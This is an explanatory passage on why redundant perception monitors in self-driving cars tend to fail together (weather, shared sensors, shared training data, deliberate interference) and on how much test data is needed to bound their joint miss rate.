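Correlated misses often have a common cause, and weather shows how this works. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of errors in clear weather and 55% in heavy rain, and 10% of the errors occur in heavy rain. Each monitor then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each type of weather, both monitors miss

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%

of all errors, not 1%, and 93% of these joint misses occur in the rain. A monitor for the driving situation could therefore prevent most of the harm by making the car slow down or stop in heavy rain, without finding a single missed object. An average over all weather would hide this, so engineers need to measure the overlap separately for each condition.

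A detector and its monitor can fail together because they share a sensor. In the runway experiment, the out-of-model-scope monitor caught 20% of wrong results on normal images but only 6% under strong noise, when the detector made four times as many errors. Other disturbances did not weaken the monitor as consistently, and under strong brightness changes it caught 34%.

Different sensors can still share a cause of failure, such as the van in front of the cyclist. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compares three camera detectors with three LiDAR detectors and finds that all six recognise pedestrians less reliably when something partly hides them. Distance affected the camera detectors more than the LiDAR detectors, so a LiDAR is more likely to help with a distant pedestrian than with a hidden one.

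Shared training data is another reason networks fail together, but separating the data helps only modestly. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. When both networks learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71. With separate images it was 0.58, and changing the network's design as well made practically no further difference. The correlation was lowest on images where the networks were unsure and close to 1 on those where they were most confident, and a check on confidence cannot catch confident errors either.

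Penalising shared errors during training could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Showing each network a different side of a three-dimensional digit worked better, although their errors were still not independent. Letters and digits are much simpler than traffic, so these results only suggest that driving systems may have a similar problem. *VaLID* (2024) reports more encouraging results on KITTI. Camera networks, including a general-purpose one not designed for driving, found objects that a specialised LiDAR detector had missed. The general-purpose network also produced false detections.

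Deliberate interference is harder to include in such calculations because an attacker can choose the conditions in which several monitors fail together, so failure rates from ordinary drives no longer apply. Ferreira and colleagues expect deliberately altered inputs to fool general-purpose monitors and recommend dedicated ones. Sensors that work on different physical principles also provide much more protection than a second network on the same camera, because the attacker must deceive all of them consistently.

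Backup systems outside driving have the same weakness. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) cites the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones. It adds that the effect of a joint failure depends on whether both channels make the same mistake. If the camera places a cyclist in the wrong lane and the LiDAR misses the cyclist, both are wrong, but comparing their outputs still reveals a contradiction.

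### What a test can prove

Suppose a monitor finds all of 3,000 independent objects. If its true miss rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% for a miss rate of 0.1%. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after a test with no misses is roughly 3 divided by the number of objects.

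The limit is much weaker for the errors a monitor is supposed to catch. If the primary channel misses 1% of the 3,000 objects, the test contains only 30 errors. A monitor that catches all 30 could still miss up to 9.5% of such errors. The Lyft test of Intel's monitor was about this size.

Successive frames of the same object are also not independent tests. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) assumes that a detector tends to repeat its error on the same object in the same surroundings. If 3,000 detections come from 100 objects, each visible in 30 frames, the test may provide only 100 independent samples. The limit then rises from 0.1% to about 3%.

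Gottschalk and colleagues suggest, as a rough assumption, that little correlation remains between frames taken 10 m apart. At 15 m/s and ten frames per second, about one frame in seven would then be independent. But frames 10 m apart still share the same weather, so an hour of driving in one snowstorm may contain thousands of separate objects and still show how the monitors perform in only that snowstorm.

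Combining monitors seems to avoid these limits. To show directly that two monitors jointly miss at most one error in a million, engineers would need about three million independent errors without a joint miss. If they could assume that the two monitors' misses are independent, they would only have to show that each monitor misses at most one error in 1,000, which takes about 3,700 errors per monitor.

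Gottschalk and colleagues calculate how many labelled frames it would take to prove that perception is safer than human drivers in Germany. In their most favourable case, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion. Using two independent systems would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion.

Engineers would therefore have to show that the correlation is low, which takes almost as much data as the direct test. In the example with one joint miss in a million, the correlation must be no higher than about 0.001. Even if the true correlation is zero, engineers would need about 2.7 million observations to show that it is within this limit with the 95% confidence that Gottschalk and colleagues use.
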